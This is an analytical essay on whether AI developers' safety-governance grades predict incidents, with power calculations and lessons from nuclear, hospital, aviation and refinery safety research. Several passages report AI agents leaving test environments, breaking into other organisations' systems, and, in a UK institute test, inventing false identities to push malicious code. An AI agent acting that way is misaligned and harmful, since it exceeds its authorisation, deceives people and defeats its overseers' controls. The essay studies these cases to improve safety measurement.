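System cards are more relevant to our question than securities filings. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao et al., 2025) compared model cards with recorded incidents and found that developers and researchers pay little attention to fraud and manipulation. This is a serious omission, since malicious use accounts for 43% of the 9,001 incidents. But this kind of comparison only shows which risks the cards neglect. To test whether the cards predict incidents, someone would have to compare the amount of fraud per user at developers whose cards cover fraud with the amount at developers whose cards don't.

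*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) links incidents to individual companies, which most of this research does not do. The study matched 320 incidents with 47 AI vendors and checked whether the vendors' policies on reporting security flaws covered the kinds of problem that had occurred. The average is about seven incidents per vendor, which is too few to compare most pairs of vendors, even with figures on how much people used their products.

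For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on top of existing models, surveyed 86, and compared their concerns with 874 recorded incidents. The respondents were generally well aware of what could go wrong, but often did too little about it when preparing a project and choosing a model. This supports the suspicion that awareness alone is a poor measure of practice. The researchers didn't link respondents to incidents at their own companies, so the study can't show whether those who did more had fewer failures.

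*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examines reports of 480 incidents for signs that the organisation had followed rules such as the EU AI Act's requirement to monitor a system after release. Organisations had detected 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring, and 87.5% of these showed at least partial compliance with that requirement, compared with 5.3% of the 456 incidents that outsiders detected.

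The researchers point out that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses problems that a company finds and fixes quietly. I think a more basic problem is that their coding rules for the monitoring requirement use the way an incident was detected as part of the evidence. If a company detects an incident itself, that counts towards meeting the requirement, so some of the large gap follows from the definition. The data also contain no organisations without incidents, so they couldn't show that monitoring prevents incidents even if the coding were perfect.

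The dataset *AI Disclosure and Corporate Misconduct Panel (U.S., 2020–2024)* follows US companies year by year, as a test of prediction requires. It relates how often their annual reports mention AI to corporate misconduct, but mentioning AI is not a safety practice, and misconduct is a much broader category than AI incidents. The list of AI terms even includes "predict", so a company's statement that it cannot predict next year's sales would apparently count as a mention of AI.

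### Grades against incident counts

Without a proper study, one shortcut is to rank the nine developers in the AI Safety Index by grade and by incidents, then see whether the two rankings match. I would use only the governance grade. Major incidents lower the overall grade, so it already partly reflects the incidents it would be used to predict.

The governance grade is less influenced by incidents, but it isn't fully independent of them. One of its four indicators covers a company's track record with whistleblowers, and a major incident can lead people to blow the whistle. The reviewers also follow the news, and one who has just read about a company's chatbot harming children may lower its governance grade too.

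The incident counts are a bigger problem because nobody seems to have published them for all nine developers. The table combines the index with what Allmendinger and colleagues disclose about the order of companies in their data. The last column covers announcements from July to September 2026.

| Developer | Governance grade | Risk assessment grade | Recorded incidents | Said its models had entered outside systems |
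|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ | Fewer than OpenAI | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | More than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C+ | Alphabet has more than OpenAI | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Fewer than OpenAI | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | No count found | None known |
| Z.ai | F | F | No count found | None known |
| xAI | F | D- | No count found | None known |
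| DeepSeek | F | F | No count found | None known |
| Mistral | F | F | No count found | None known |

Even the partial order differs between sources. MIT's older page put OpenAI first and Meta second, while Alphabet comes first in the newer data. The newer study draws on more databases and also counts companies that deployed a system without building it. Its count for Alphabet includes incidents involving products that have little to do with Google DeepMind's governance. In one, a change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

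We have rough information for four developers, which is too few for any match between their practices and incident records to be statistically significant. Four developers can be ranked in 24 ways, so the two rankings would match perfectly or be exactly reversed by chance one time in 12, more often than the usual limit of one in 20.

Counts for all nine would help less than one might hope. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation,

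ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of developers and d is the difference between a developer's positions in the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. With nine developers, the correlation must reach about 0.70 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. For 0.70, the squared differences can add up to at most 36, so a typical developer can be only about two places out.

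This test would usually miss a real but moderate relationship. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of nine developers would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance would require about 30 developers. Errors in the grades make a correlation even harder to detect. If half of the variation in the grades is noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.42, and detecting that would take more than 40 developers. There may not be 40 companies that train comparable models. The governance grades also don't distinguish between Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which all got an F.

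If somebody collects the nine counts and finds no significant correlation, we should change our minds very little. A strong correlation would be more interesting, but the most likely explanation would be size, because raw counts mostly reflect how many people use a product.

### The summer of 2026 as a forward test

A better test would use grades from before the incidents. The Future of Life Institute's grades come close to this, because it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Between July and September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each disclosed or confirmed that their models had entered other organisations' systems. These four developers had the best grades, both overall and on governance.

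The chance of drawing exactly these four from the nine developers at random is 1 in 126. That figure overstates the evidence, because we had seen the pattern before we tested it. The four cases also aren't independent, since Google and Meta used the same contractor and OpenAI's announcement may have prompted the others to check their own tests. Still, the pattern is probably more than luck. Something associated with good grades seems to make such announcements more likely.

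The comparison isn't a true forecast, because some of the events happened before the grades and only became public afterward. Anthropic's misconfigured tests went back to April. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of 18 cases in which AI agents broke rules, also cites a laboratory's finding that agents were probing public data providers for weaknesses as early as March.

Capability is one possible explanation. A model has to be good at hacking to break into a company by accident, and the Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown security flaws and wrote working attacks, some for under $50 a run. If capability is the main cause, developers with poor grades will start to have the same incidents once their models are equally good at hacking. If they don't, that would be evidence against this explanation.

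Developers also differ in how much they test, and the index has some evidence of this. Its risk assessment domain covers tests for dangerous capabilities. The four developers that announced break-ins have the four best grades in that domain, while xAI got a D- and the other four got an F. Many of the known break-ins happened during these tests, so a developer that runs few such tests has few opportunities for this kind of accident. However, the low grades may partly reflect secrecy rather than a lack of testing.

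Differences in exposure could hide a large difference in safety. For example, a well-graded developer that runs 10,000 hours of hacking tests at a rate of 2 break-ins per 10,000 hours would have 2 break-ins on average. A badly graded developer that runs 500 hours at twice that rate would average 0.2. It would have none about 82% of the time (e^−0.2), and would then look safer despite being twice as dangerous per hour.

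Differences in candour may also explain the pattern. In the SEC data, companies reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves, whereas the developers made or confirmed the summer's announcements. Hugging Face had noticed its own breach, so that one would have become public anyway. A less dramatic break-in might stay secret if the developer never looked for it or decided to keep quiet. Researchers could test this explanation by counting only the break-ins that victims or outside researchers discovered. If candour explains the pattern, the badly graded developers should make up a larger share of those.

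Finally, the grades may not predict this kind of incident. The summer's events are consistent with that, but they are also consistent with good governance halving the risk per hour of testing, if the well-governed developers do far more testing with more capable models. I think capability and testing explain most of the pattern, but the public record isn't enough to determine how much.

An outside test can remove some of these complications. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access to the internet. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the agents did things that nobody had authorised in 10 of the 122 runs, 19 times in all. Among other things, they invented false identities to try to talk a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Because the institute counted both the incidents and the runs,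 the result depended much less on how candid the developers were and how much testing they were willing to do. But the test covered only two developers, both near the top of the index, and would have to include the other seven before we could use it to assess the grades.

The result could also differ for other kinds of harm. xAI has an F for governance, and Grok has a bad record of producing sexualised images, which fits the idea that poor governance leads to harmful products. But those images were public before the grading, so the grade can't count as a successful forecast of them.

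### How many incidents a comparison needs

Suppose developers A and B have the same exposure, but B's true incident rate is twice A's. B should then cause about two thirds of their combined incidents instead of half. With only six incidents, a four-to-two split is almost no evidence of a difference, because equally safe developers often produce it. We would need about 68 incidents in total, with 23 expected at A and 45 at B, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

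The approximate formula is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²,

where n is the total number of incidents and p is the share we expect B to cause. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A smaller difference in rates brings p closer to a half, and the number of incidents rises very quickly.

| B's rate compared with A's | B's expected share | Total incidents needed |
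|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 75% | 29 |
| 2 times | 67% | 68 |
| 1.5 times | 60% | 194 |
| 1.25 times | 56% | about 630 |

Williams and Scurrell report that the AI Index counted 362 incidents worldwide in 2025. If OpenAI accounted for 14% of that total and Meta for 10%, as in MIT's older figures, they would have about 87 incidents between them. That would be enough to detect whether one had twice the other's incident rate, if their exposure were equal. Two developers with 1% each would have about seven incidents a year between them and would need more than nine years to accumulate enough. By then, both would have replaced their models many times and probably much of their staff.

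Exposure is rarely equal, which further increases the number of incidents needed. If A is used ten times as much as B and B's incident rate is twice A's, we need about 134 incidents in total, because B contributes so few of them.

These calculations also assume that incidents happen independently, which they often don't. A single misconfigured test can let several agents out, and one flaw in a popular product can hurt many customers in a week. If such clusters make the variance of the counts three times what it would be for independent incidents (the excess is called overdispersion), the number of incidents required rises from 68 to about 200.

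What counts as one incident also matters. The AI Incident Database's *ai agent system developers* page has a single entry for the Hugging Face breach, which involved about 700 agents. The database gives at least two of Anthropic's break-ins separate entries, although Anthropic disclosed them together. Both choices are reasonable, since Anthropic's models attacked different victims. But in a comparison based on 68 incidents, a few decisions like this could change the result.

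Collecting more incidents reduces the influence of luck but not of reporting bias, so it may only make us more confident in a wrong answer.

### Zeros and disasters

Many developers will have no recorded incidents of a particular kind, and it's tempting to read this as a rate of zero. A simple rule gives the highest rate that is still plausible. If incidents happen independently at a rate r, the chance of seeing none over an exposure E is e^(−rE). This chance falls to 5% when rE is about 3, so the upper limit of the rate, with 95% confidence, is

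r = 3 / E.

A developer with no break-ins in 1,000 hours of testing could therefore have a true rate as high as 3 per 1,000 hours. That is more than seven times the estimated rate of a developer with 4 break-ins in 10,000 hours, which is 0.4 per 1,000 hours.

The same rule works for test runs. The agents in the UK institute's test misbehaved in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If Mistral's model went through 30 such runs without trouble, its true rate could still be as high as about 10%, so we couldn't call it safer. Lowering that upper limit below 1% would take 300 clean runs. The rule also assumes that someone notices every incident. If the developer notices only half, the limit doubles.

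Severity is even harder to predict than frequency, because a few incidents may cause a large share of the harm. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. For an invented example, suppose that every incident costs at least $10,000, and that the chance of a cost above x dollars is

(10,000 / x)^1.2.

Suppose that half of all incidents cost less than about $18,000 but the average is $60,000, and that the one incident in 250 that costs more than $1 million accounts for about 40% of the expected harm. A developer with 50 incidents a year then has an 82% chance of having no incident above $1 million in a given year. Its record will usually understate its risk by a wide margin, and in the occasional bad year will greatly overstate it.

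Two developers with identical practices could have very different total losses for years, purely by luck. Trout and colleagues find a falling ratio of incidents to use, but they accept that it doesn't describe how losses are distributed, so it could fall while the expected damage rises. A comparison of developers should first predict how often incidents happen. Near misses and tests of dangerous behaviour will probably be more useful for predicting severity than waiting for enough disasters to compare.

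### Confounders, reverse causation and gaming

Even with enough incidents and good exposure figures, a comparison could mislead if the developers' products differ. In the following invented example, developer B's systems cause twice as many incidents per million hours as developer A's, both in ordinary chat and when acting as agents.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Chat incidents per million hours | 1 | 2 |
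| Agent incidents per million hours | 20 | 40 |
| Share of hours worked by agents | 30% | 5% |
| All incidents per million hours | 6.7 | 3.9 |

Developer A is safer in each kind of use but looks much worse overall, because its customers do more of the riskier kind. Comparing chat with chat and agents with agents removes this confounder, but it splits the incidents into smaller groups, each of which needs enough incidents for a comparison.

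Other plausible confounders are company size, model capability, type of customer, amount of testing and press attention. A regression can adjust for these five factors in principle, but it would also have to estimate the effect of the governance grade and the overall average. That makes seven quantities to estimate from nine data points, one for each developer, so the result would depend almost entirely on the quirks of one or two companies.

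Developers also change their practices after incidents, so an incident can lead to stricter rules. Someone who compared developers in the winter after the Hugging Face breach would find unusually strict rules at OpenAI after an unusually bad year, and might wrongly conclude that strict rules cause breaches.

Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk in its filings. Only 6% of these came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Most companies started at around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. Their own incidents therefore had little visible influence on what they told investors. Incidents may affect staffing and internal rules more, since a company risks more by leaving a flaw in its test environment than by leaving a filing unchanged.

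Developers can also score better on a measure of their safety practices without improving them. In April 2026, hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to hand over Instagram accounts. In its next filing, Meta mentioned AI agents more often in its warning about security risks but did not acknowledge that such an incident had already happened. Anyone scoring the breadth of Meta's disclosures would have recorded an improvement.

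The AI Safety Index is vulnerable to the same problem, because the institute publishes its indicators and developers know what will earn credit. Publishing a whistleblowing policy is much easier than creating a company where people dare to use it. The institute's summary describes stated commitments as "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". A measure may therefore predict incidents well at first but stop doing so once companies aim for it. Researchers could check whether rising scores go along with better results in tests that developers can't prepare for.

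### A design that could work

The most promising approach is to follow each developer over time and check whether its incident rate changes after its practices change. This removes many confounders, because a developer's customers, fame and openness usually change more slowly than its practices.

Suppose that a developer gives its safety team the power to stop launches, and its rate then falls from 4 incidents per million hours to 3, a fall of 25%. Over the same period, the rate at developers that changed nothing falls by 10%, perhaps because models in general got better. The change in practice then goes along with a fall of about 17% beyond the general trend (0.75 / 0.90 = 0.83). A regression can do this for all the developers together:

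log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + developer effect + quarter effect + b × practice + c × capability.

The developer effect controls for lasting differences between companies, and the quarter effect controls for anything that affects all of them at once, such as a surge of press interest in AI. "Practice" should be measured in the quarter before the incidents, to reduce the risk of reverse causation. If b is negative, better practice is associated with fewer incidents in the following quarter.

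Practices change often enough to make this possible. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, the overall grade rose at Meta and fell at OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek. But the method also changed, and a small change in a grade may only mean that a reviewer graded more strictly. Recording specific, dated changes would be better, such as a new veto over launches, a cut in safety staff or the start of monitoring for a type of test. Anonymous staff surveys would add a measure that doesn't depend on what the company publishes.

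Detecting that a new practice halves the incident rate still takes 68 incidents, about 45 before the change and 23 after it if exposure stays the same. One developer may never have that many incidents of one type. If five developers make similar changes, each needs only about 14, plus more to allow for clusters and the general trend.

The comparison needs an exposure figure for each developer in each quarter. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, while OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the other chatbots grew from about 35 million users to about 570 million. Their combined incidents could have risen sixteenfold with no change in the rate per user, while ChatGPT's could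 have risen only sixfold. The estimates are crude, because many people use several chatbots and the figures don't separate a quick question from a day of agent work. Developers have far better numbers and could share them confidentially with a regulator or an independent research group.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) models the delay between an event and its appearance in a database, so that the latest quarter doesn't look safe only because the reports haven't arrived. It also uses Google search trends to separate a real increase in risk from an increase in public attention. To compare developers, researchers would need the search trend for each company, since a famous developer's failures attract more coverage.

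I would add a common test for every developer's models, similar to the UK institute's, because it avoids reporting bias. If one model misbehaves in 8% of runs and another in 4%, about 550 runs of each should be enough to detect the difference with 80% power. For nine developers with one model each, that is roughly 5,000 runs. Models may behave better when they detect that they are being tested, and the results would leave out everything that depends on customers. But the test would provide a second outcome to compare with the incident databases. If good practice predicts fewer recorded incidents but doesn't predict better results in the common test, we should suspect that differences in reporting or customers explain the first result.

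Researchers should publish their predictions before the incidents happen. With so many possible measures of practice, types of incident and units of exposure, somebody who tries enough combinations will find a correlation. Even if practices had no relationship to incidents, testing 20 independent combinations would give about a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. A registered plan would name one main combination, explain how to treat shared contractors and zero counts, and give an expected number of incidents for each developer. It would also include, for comparison, a simple forecast based only on last year's incident rate and the growth in use.

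The next edition of the AI Safety Index would be a convenient place to start. Researchers could register forecasts on the day it comes out, count incidents by the date the harm began, and wait several months after the end of the year for late reports before comparing the forecasts with what happened.

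## Safety culture as a predictor of accidents in nuclear power, medicine, aviation and industry

Forecasts based on AI developers' grades would take more than a year to check. Researchers in older industries have compared safety culture with accidents for decades, using more organisations and better records. They usually find fewer accidents where safety culture is better. But the relationship is modest, and some of it may arise because accidents change the culture. The evidence is also much stronger for cuts and falls than for explosions.

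### Injuries at work

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis that combined 90 studies of factories, hospitals, oil platforms and other workplaces, giving larger studies more weight. In 13 samples covering 421 work groups and organisations, the correlation between safety climate and accidents was −0.34, meaning that groups with a better climate tended to have fewer accidents. The correlation strengthened to −0.39 after correcting for errors in the questionnaires.

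To see how useful this is for forecasting, suppose we pick two groups at random and bet that the one with the better climate has fewer accidents. If both measures follow a bell curve, our chance of winning is

1/2 + arcsin(0.34) / π = 61%.

This uses the uncorrected correlation because a forecaster has only the imperfect questionnaire. Someone who chose between pairs of suppliers on this basis would choose the more dangerous one about four times in ten, compared with five in ten by coin toss.

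For individual workers (27,639 people in 27 samples), the correlation was only −0.11. One person's opinion of a workplace depends partly on temperament. Luck also has a large influence on whether one person has an accident, since most people have none in a given year whatever the climate. Averaging over a group reduces both effects.

Workers often supplied both the climate scores and the accident figures, so a worker in a bad mood might have made both look worse. But at group level, the corrected correlation was stronger when the accident figures came from medical or official records (−0.42) than when workers reported them (−0.21, from only two samples). The result is therefore probably not an artifact of the questionnaires.

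The order of events is a bigger problem, because most of the 90 studies measured climate and accidents at about the same time or looked back at earlier accidents. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010) separated studies by whether the climate measurement or the accidents came first, and left out those where the order was unclear.

| Order of measurement | Level | Samples | Size | Corrected correlation |
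|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries, then climate | Groups | 10 | 251 groups | −0.29 |
| Climate, then injuries | Groups | 11 | About 450 groups | −0.24 |
| Injuries, then climate | Individuals | 32 | 16,011 people | −0.16 |

So injuries predicted later climate (−0.29) at least as well as climate predicted later injuries (−0.24). This may be because a worker who has just seen a colleague injured will probably give management a lower score in the next survey. The difference is too small to show that one direction is stronger, but the result means that researchers can't safely treat a same-year correlation as the effect of climate on injuries.

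An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke (2006) had found the opposite, a stronger correlation when climate was measured before the injuries (−0.33) than when it was measured after them (−0.22). But Clarke mixed studies of individuals with studies of groups. Beus and colleagues found 32 samples of individuals in which climate was measured after the injuries and only one, of 49 workers, in which it was measured before. Correlations are weaker in studies of individuals, so mixing the two kinds of study could have produced much of the difference Clarke found.

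The effect of past injuries on climate also makes climate less useful as a forecast. Suppose a group's injury rate in one year correlates at 0.6 with its rate in the next, because some jobs are more dangerous than others. If climate had no effect on injuries and only reflected past ones, it would still correlate at about −0.29 × 0.6 = −0.17 with future injuries. The observed correlation of −0.24 is not much stronger. Under this assumption, a forecaster who already knew last year's injury rate would gain very little from the survey.

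A five-year hospital study by Neal and Griffin (2006) had a similar result. According to Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, the study found that a good group climate predicted greater motivation to work safely, which led to safer behaviour, which in turn predicted fewer accidents the following year. Climate alone did not predict those accidents, but the study had only 33 groups and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

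An experiment is better evidence of cause. Christian and colleagues include one that Zohar ran in 33 groups of equipment maintenance workers. Managers gave some supervisors weekly feedback on how often those supervisors talked to their workers about safety. Minor injuries fell and climate scores rose. This suggests that changing what supervisors do can prevent accidents, at least small ones that workers can avoid by taking more care.

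Some survey questions also predict injuries better than others. Beus and colleagues found the most reliable results for questions about management's commitment to safety, which had a correlation of −0.30 with later injuries. Groups that rated their safety procedures highly tended to have slightly more injuries later (a correlation of 0.19), though with 96 groups this may be due to chance.

Many questionnaires also ask how dangerous the job is, which Beus and colleagues consider a mistake. Firefighting, for example, is dangerous even in the best-run fire service. These questions made the link between past injuries and safety climate look stronger, because a dangerous job leads to both more injuries and a worse climate score.

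Among studies that measured safety climate before counting injuries, those that counted injuries over longer periods found weaker relationships between the two. The average period was about nine months, which is already long compared with the time between many AI releases.

Workplace researchers had hundreds of groups doing similar work to study, and employers know how many hours people work. But Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of workplace injuries go unreported. The people who answer these surveys are also the ones who get hurt, whereas an AI developer's staff mostly make decisions that affect users and strangers, so the correlations may be quite different at AI developers.

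### Nuclear power plants

Nuclear power is a closer comparison in this respect, because researchers there have studied the performance of the whole plant. In the summer of 2010, Morrow and colleagues surveyed staff at 63 nuclear power sites, 97% of those in the United States. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site and got usable answers from 2,876 people. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table gives eight of these measures.

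| Performance measure | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings linked to safety culture | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Level of regulatory oversight | −0.23 | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31 |
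| Staff accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

With 63 sites, a correlation has to be about 0.25 in size to be statistically significant, and the last figure in the table falls just short. The overall culture score correlated significantly with six of the 11 measures in the same year and seven in the next. Chance alone would produce about one significant result among the 22. Because the measures overlap, the 13 significant results are weaker evidence than 13 independent ones would be, but they are still hard to explain by chance.

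Morrow and colleagues conclude that the same-year relationships were generally stronger and more consistent. This isn't true of the overall score, whose 11 correlations average −0.26 in the same year and −0.27 in the next. The score therefore seems to contain some information about the future. But Morrow and colleagues did not test whether it improved on a forecast from the previous year's performance, so low-scoring sites may have been those that already had problems.

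Some of the outcomes also depend on inspectors' judgement. An inspector who has heard that a site has a poor culture may be quicker to link a finding to culture. Shutdowns and lost output depend less on inspectors' judgement, and the survey still predicted both a year ahead. If two sites were compared, the one with the better score would have fewer shutdowns about 59% of the time.

Even 63 sites were too few for more detailed forecasts. Morrow and colleagues divided the survey into nine parts, such as training quality and willingness to raise concerns, and put them into one regression. Together, the nine parts explained 20% of the variation in the next year's emergency shutdowns, but only 6% after adjustment for the number of predictors.

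The part that asked whether staff felt personally responsible for safety was nearly useless, unlike some of the other eight. The average answer was 6.54 out of 7. Almost everybody agrees that raising safety concerns is their responsibility, so the answers don't help identify which sites have a problem. Questions about what colleagues and managers do were more informative. If an AI developer reports that nearly all its staff care about safety, we should expect its competitors to get the same result.

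These outcomes don't include a nuclear disaster, because none of the sites had one in those two years. Morrow and colleagues say that accidents in this industry are so rare that researchers have to use less serious events instead. An emergency shutdown is also partly a success, since the plant stopped when it should. The study makes it plausible that safety culture affects the risk of a meltdown, but it can't show by how much.

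The researchers could do this because one regulator inspects every plant and the plants' technology changes slowly. They could also count shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation, which accounts for how long each reactor ran. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has looked for weaknesses in safety culture since 2006, after damage was found in a reactor at the Davis-Besse plant, according to the NRC's *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*. No comparable inspectors visit every AI developer and record their findings in the same form each year.

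### Hospitals

In medicine, researchers have studied whether incident reports can show which hospitals are safe. Hospital staff in England report harm and near misses to a national system. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data in acute hospitals* (Hutchinson et al., 2009) compared hospitals' reporting rates with a survey of their staff. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better survey results on safety culture and better ratings for risk management, but their death rates were neither higher nor lower than expected for their patients.

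A high reporting rate may therefore be a sign that staff are willing to speak up, but it is a poor measure of how many patients the hospital harms. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) later studied about 5.9 million reports in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* They also found no relationship between reporting rates and deaths, and advised against using the rates to judge hospitals' safety. Hospitals with more reports did face fewer legal claims, and staff reported more where they trusted the hospital to keep reports confidential.

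Death rates are an imperfect test because most hospital deaths have nothing to do with errors, so reports could contain some information about safety that death rates miss. But a regulator who punished the hospitals with the most reports would probably punish some of the most open ones, and would teach the others to report less.

The nuclear results seem to show the opposite, because sites with more complaints to the regulator had worse cultures. Morrow and colleagues found fewer complaints at sites where staff said that people questioned things and reported problems promptly. Staff probably go to a regulator mostly when they don't trust their employer to fix the problem. This suggests that AI developers should count internal reports separately from complaints to outsiders, since a rise in internal reports may be good news even if a rise in outside complaints isn't.

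Hospitals can also measure harm without waiting for reports, by having reviewers look for signs of it in the case notes of a sample of patients. According to *Patient safety indicators for England from hospital administrative data*, such reviews find adverse events in 4–16% of patients admitted to hospital. The paper describes voluntary reports as unlikely to be reliable for monitoring safety, because so many events go unreported.

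AI developers could do something similar with their logs. Suppose independent reviewers read a random sample of 10,000 agent sessions and find harm in 30, of which users had reported 6. The incident rate would be about 0.3% and the reporting rate about 20%. Reviewers would need access to private data and would miss harm that happened after the session ended.

Improvement would be hard to detect even with better data. *What is the NHS Safety Thermometer?* found limited evidence of measurable improvement in the safety of English hospitals over a decade, despite many national programmes, except in certain infections. It also found that the available methods take a lot of time and are often poor at detecting change. The limited evidence could therefore mean that the programmes did not work or that the methods missed some of the improvement.

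### Airlines

Airlines have much better records of their worst accidents than hospitals or AI developers, since nobody can hide a crashed airliner. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett measures an airline's safety by the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight will die:

death risk per flight = sum of the shares of passengers killed in each crash / number of flights.

A crash that kills everybody on board counts as 1, and one that kills a quarter of the passengers counts as 0.25. The result doesn't depend on how full the plane was, which is sensible because carrying fewer passengers doesn't make an airline safer.

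Barnett and Alexander Wang (2000), in *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, compared passengers' risk of death with non-fatal incidents at US airlines in the 1990s. Airlines with more incidents did not have a higher death risk. If anything, theirs was slightly lower.

Many minor airline incidents, such as an injury in turbulence or a collision with a vehicle on the ground, have little in common with the causes of fatal crashes. An airline that records more incidents may also be more attentive, so if it is safer, that doesn't mean the incidents made it safer.

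Luck is another explanation. Suppose an airline flies 500,000 flights a year and averages one fatal crash per 5 million flights. It has a 50% chance of going seven years without one, and an airline of the same size that is twice as dangerous has a 25% chance. Even with complete records of every flight, researchers may not be able to tell which airline is safer.

Barnett and Wang's result is therefore weak evidence that minor incidents and fatal crashes are unrelated, but a good reason not to rank airlines by minor incidents. The same caution applies to using counts of false citations or rude chatbot replies to predict which AI developer will have the next serious breach.

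Aviation also has the advantage that competing airlines often fly the same aircraft, so comparing them mostly means comparing how they operate it. Each AI developer builds its own models, so the effects of its practices are hard to separate from those of its technology. The closest equivalent would be to compare companies that use the same model for the same work, but this would help in studying the safety culture of AI's customers, not its developers.

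### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured about 180. Operators restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and caught fire. BP then asked a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its US refineries.

Engineers distinguish personal safety (preventing slips, falls and cuts) from process safety (keeping dangerous substances inside the pipes and tanks). Helmets and handrails improve personal safety but don't stop a corroded pipe from bursting. The Baker panel reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that its refineries were safe from process accidents.

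An invented example shows how the total can mislead. A refinery has 100 injuries a year, 96 from slips, cuts and falls and 4 from leaks. A safety campaign halves the first group to 48, while reduced maintenance doubles the injuries from leaks to 8. The total drops by 44%, to 56, and managers may get a bonus for it. But if explosions have the same causes as leaks, the risk of a disaster has doubled.

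A few months before the explosion, managers at Texas City hired a consultancy called Telos to survey and interview staff. Many workers told Telos that they feared a catastrophe, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation. Their answers pointed to a danger that the injury rate had not shown. This is only one case, though, and we don't know how often workers elsewhere express the same fear and no explosion follows.

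Official investigations have blamed safety culture for many other disasters, including the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. The National Academies' *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) calls Japan's lack of a strong nuclear safety culture "an important contributing factor" to that accident. These investigations may well be right but, like investigations of AI incidents, they leave out organisations where nothing went wrong.

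Small accidents can be good warnings of a large one when they have the same cause. Kroll and colleagues cite the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed and injured hospital patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators were too confident in the design, so they ignored or discounted early incidents. An overdose from the machine was far more informative about the risk of another overdose than any number of patient falls.

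The oil industry has since tried to apply this lesson. An American Petroleum Institute standard has companies count serious leaks, smaller leaks, times a safety system had to activate, and lapses such as overdue inspections. The smaller events happen often enough to analyse and could plausibly share causes with an explosion.

An AI developer could keep a similar count for agents that escape their limits:

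| Oil refinery | AI developer |
|---|---|
| Serious leak | An agent enters another organisation's systems |
| Smaller leak | An agent leaves its test environment but does no harm |
| A safety system has to step in | A control blocks an attempted escape |
| Overdue inspection | Staff leave a security alert unresolved |

For weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had events of this kind, such as the agents' unauthorised internet access in May. A high count in the third row could also mean that the controls work well, so readers can interpret it only if they know the number of agent hours and someone has checked how the developer looks for such events.

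### What carries over to AI developers

The advice to measure warnings that share a cause with the accident and the finding that openness can raise the number of reports should both hold for almost any technology. They depend on simple logic and on how people behave when they fear punishment, so they should apply to AI even if AI models don't resemble reactors.

Because there are few AI developers, researchers could also compare teams within them. Christian and colleagues had 421 groups and organisations because many of the studies they used compared groups within a company. A large developer has many teams that train, test or deploy agents. Researchers would need about 134 teams, or 27 at each of five developers, to detect a correlation of −0.24 between a team's climate and its later incidents with 80% power. The developers would have to record which team was responsible for each incident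 and how many hours each team's agents worked. To study incidents that result from a decision by top management, researchers would still have to compare companies.

The surveys should include questions about what managers do when a launch is late and a test looks bad, since questions about management's commitment have the best record of predicting accidents. They should leave out questions about how dangerous staff think their work is, or at least keep those answers separate. Staff at the developer with the most capable models may correctly say their work is the most dangerous, even if the company is unusually careful.

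The correlations are unlikely to be the same size in AI labs. A refinery worker who follows the rules more carefully reduces their own risk that day, but an AI researcher may follow every rule and still train a model that behaves badly in a situation nobody tested. If many serious AI incidents come from such surprises, safety culture will predict them less well than it predicts injuries, but it could predict them as well or better if most come from ignored warnings and rushed launches. The investigations so far have found some incidents of each kind.

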